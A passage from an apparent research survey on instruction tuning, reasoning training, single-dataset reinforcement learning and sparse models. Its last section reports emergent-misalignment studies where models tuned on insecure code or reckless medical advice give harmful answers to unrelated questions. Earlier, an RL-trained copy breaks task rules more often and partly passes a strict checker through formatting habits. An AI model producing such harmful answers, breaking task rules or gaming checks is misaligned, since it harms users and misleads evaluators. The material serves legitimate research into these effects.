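In all three families, training from an instruction-tuned model gave better results on the familiar constraints and worse results on the new ones than training from a base model. The runs from base models also used a prompt that encourages reasoning and allowed answers of up to 10,240 tokens, five times the usual limit in the study, so the comparison doesn't establish that instruction tuning harms generalisation. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base models' better results on new constraints to the reasoning. Skipping the supervised stage also left the Qwen model weak on other tasks. It scored 15.3 on GSM8K and 26.0 on BBH, while the Tülu model scored 83.2 and 68.9 after the same kind of training.

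Work reviewed in the survey could reconcile such results. In that work, supervised tuning before reinforcement learning mainly helped weak base models and could harm strong ones. If this holds at larger sizes, instruction tuning would contribute less as base models improve, as happened in the LLaMA family in 2023. Frontier developers have the data to check this, but the experiments above used models of 11 billion parameters or fewer.

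### Does reasoning training weaken instruction following?

Much of the reinforcement learning in 2025 focused on maths and programming, where a program can check the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports training models from the Qwen-2.5 and Qwen-2.5-Math families on maths problems, using supervised tuning or reinforcement learning. Both methods improved reasoning but neither improved instruction following, and the paper describes a trade-off between the two abilities. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and a second benchmark, and found that explicit reasoning before an answer could lower the share of instructions followed.

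Models are worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, would reason in a requested language or format, or within a requested length. The best model complied in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and compliance fell as the problems got harder.

Yet reasoning models now lead on IFBench, and reasoning appeared to help Pyatkin and colleagues' base models. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever it rewards. Training on maths problems rewards the right number, however the model presents it. Microsoft's training mix for MAI-Thinking-1 also included instruction following, and NVIDIA's for Nemotron 3 Ultra included chat and general usability. Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 16 points on IFBench during reinforcement learning, and 7 on MultiChallenge, which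 tests whether a model retains instructions from earlier in a conversation. Narrow training data therefore caused the weakening seen in 2025, and the wider mixes of 2026 seem to have avoided it, at least for instructions about the final answer.

### One dataset at a time

Training on a mix of tasks makes it hard to see what each kind contributes. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) started with a 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had already tuned. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA to train five copies, each on a single kind of task: software engineering, requests with many constraints, office work with software tools, reading charts, or questions about documents. They then compared each copy with the starting model under identical conditions.

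Each of the five copies improved in its own field, by 4.5 to 13.8 points across 12 benchmarks. The copy trained on constraints went from 72.3 to 76.8 on IFBench. Results on tasks further from the training data varied much more, as this selection shows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests with constraints | Conversations (MultiChallenge) | +8.3 | 5.5 to 11.2 |
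| Documents | Office tasks with software tools (AutomationBench) | +8.0 | 5.2 to 11.0 |
| Software engineering | Terminal tasks in an unfamiliar agent program | +1.6 | −2.2 to 5.4 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | −0.5 | −2.7 to 1.8 |
| Charts, with tools for measuring them | Charts, without tools | +0.2 | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Charts, with tools for measuring them | Reasoning about text in images, without tools | −0.3 | −1.7 to 1.1 |

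The second row is the most striking because the document training included no office software. Mehta and Chen compared attempts side by side and found that the document-trained copy looked things up more often before acting. On tasks that came with a spreadsheet, the share of attempts that never opened the spreadsheet or file store fell from 27.5 to 11.7 per cent. But this copy also broke task rules more often, in 40.0 per cent of cases, up from 34.7 per cent. The copy trained directly on office work gained more, 12.7 points, and broke fewer rules.

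The chart rows fit the same explanation. With tools, the copy trained on charts gained 11.2 points on one benchmark, mostly because it measured the marks with code, while the starting model had estimated them by eye. The gain disappeared without tools because the copy had learned a way of working that carried over only to tests that allowed it.

Even the gain on IFBench came partly from formatting. The trained copy used unrequested bold type in 5.8 per cent of answers, down from 17.1, which helps answers pass a strict checking program. But on one constraint, indenting each line further than the last, its success rate fell from 56.9 to 33.3 per cent because it tended to put the lines in a code block, whose unindented markers broke the pattern.

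Both researchers work at Surge AI, which sells the kind of data they tested, although eight of the 12 main benchmarks came from other groups. *LIFT* (2026) cites two other projects, one also from Surge AI, in which gains from rewards based on expert-written checklists carried over to held-out instruction benchmarks. The study shows most clearly so far what one dataset adds to a large model, but it can't replace a test of the supervised stage because it used reinforcement learning on a finished model.

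### Sparse models

Nemotron 3 Ultra and MAI-Thinking-1 are both sparse, or mixture-of-experts, models. Each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small selector that sends each token to a few of them. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 22 of 512 experts per layer for each token, so it runs a tenth of its parameters. Dense models, such as T5 and LLaMA, run all of their parameters.

Sparse models complicate any rule about size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra has four times as many parameters as FLAN but uses less than half as many per token as FLAN does. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used per token determines most of its computation. Either might matter for learning new tasks.

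*Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023), the Flan-MoE study, tuned sparse models on Flan data and found larger gains from tuning than in dense models. The sparse models performed better on language understanding, question answering and reasoning, with no increase in computation or memory. Most of them were encoder-decoders, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to large decoder-only models.

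Results from 2026 clearly show that supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning works on sparse single-stack models of up to a trillion parameters. (Nemotron 3 Ultra is not a pure transformer, since many of its layers replace attention with Mamba, which compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size.) These results don't establish whether sparse models gain more from tuning than dense ones do. That comparison requires a dense model with the same pretraining data and computation per token, but NVIDIA's scores after each stage come from a single sparse model.

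### When narrow tuning spreads

Unwanted generalisation provides some evidence on the effect of model size, because researchers have measured it using the same tuning method on models of widely varying size. In emergent misalignment, a model tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o. They tuned one copy of each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model rated each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment with human values.

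The table shows how much lower the copy tuned on insecure code scored, in two runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Total parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
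| Seven others | 4B to 120B | No effect | No effect |

The only two open models that showed the effect in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion, the correlation between the effect and model size was 0.67. This fits the idea that larger models generalise more broadly from narrow training. Wei and colleagues had proposed a beneficial form of this idea for FLAN.

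But the correlation is based on very few large models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were, if anything, less affected. Schreiber and Goldstein measured size by total parameters, although DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are sparse and use only about 37 billion and 22 billion parameters per token. That is fewer than the dense Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the effect in one of two runs. Size can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted about twice as far as its base model. Models that started better aligned tended to shift further, so earlier tuning may also matter.

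How closely the test questions resembled the training data made a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 gave worse answers to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Small models thus generalised to questions close to their training data, but only the largest generalised consistently from code to human relations. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before their other answers changed. Each model made only one pass through the code examples, so longer training might have led some of the smaller ones to generalise in the same way.
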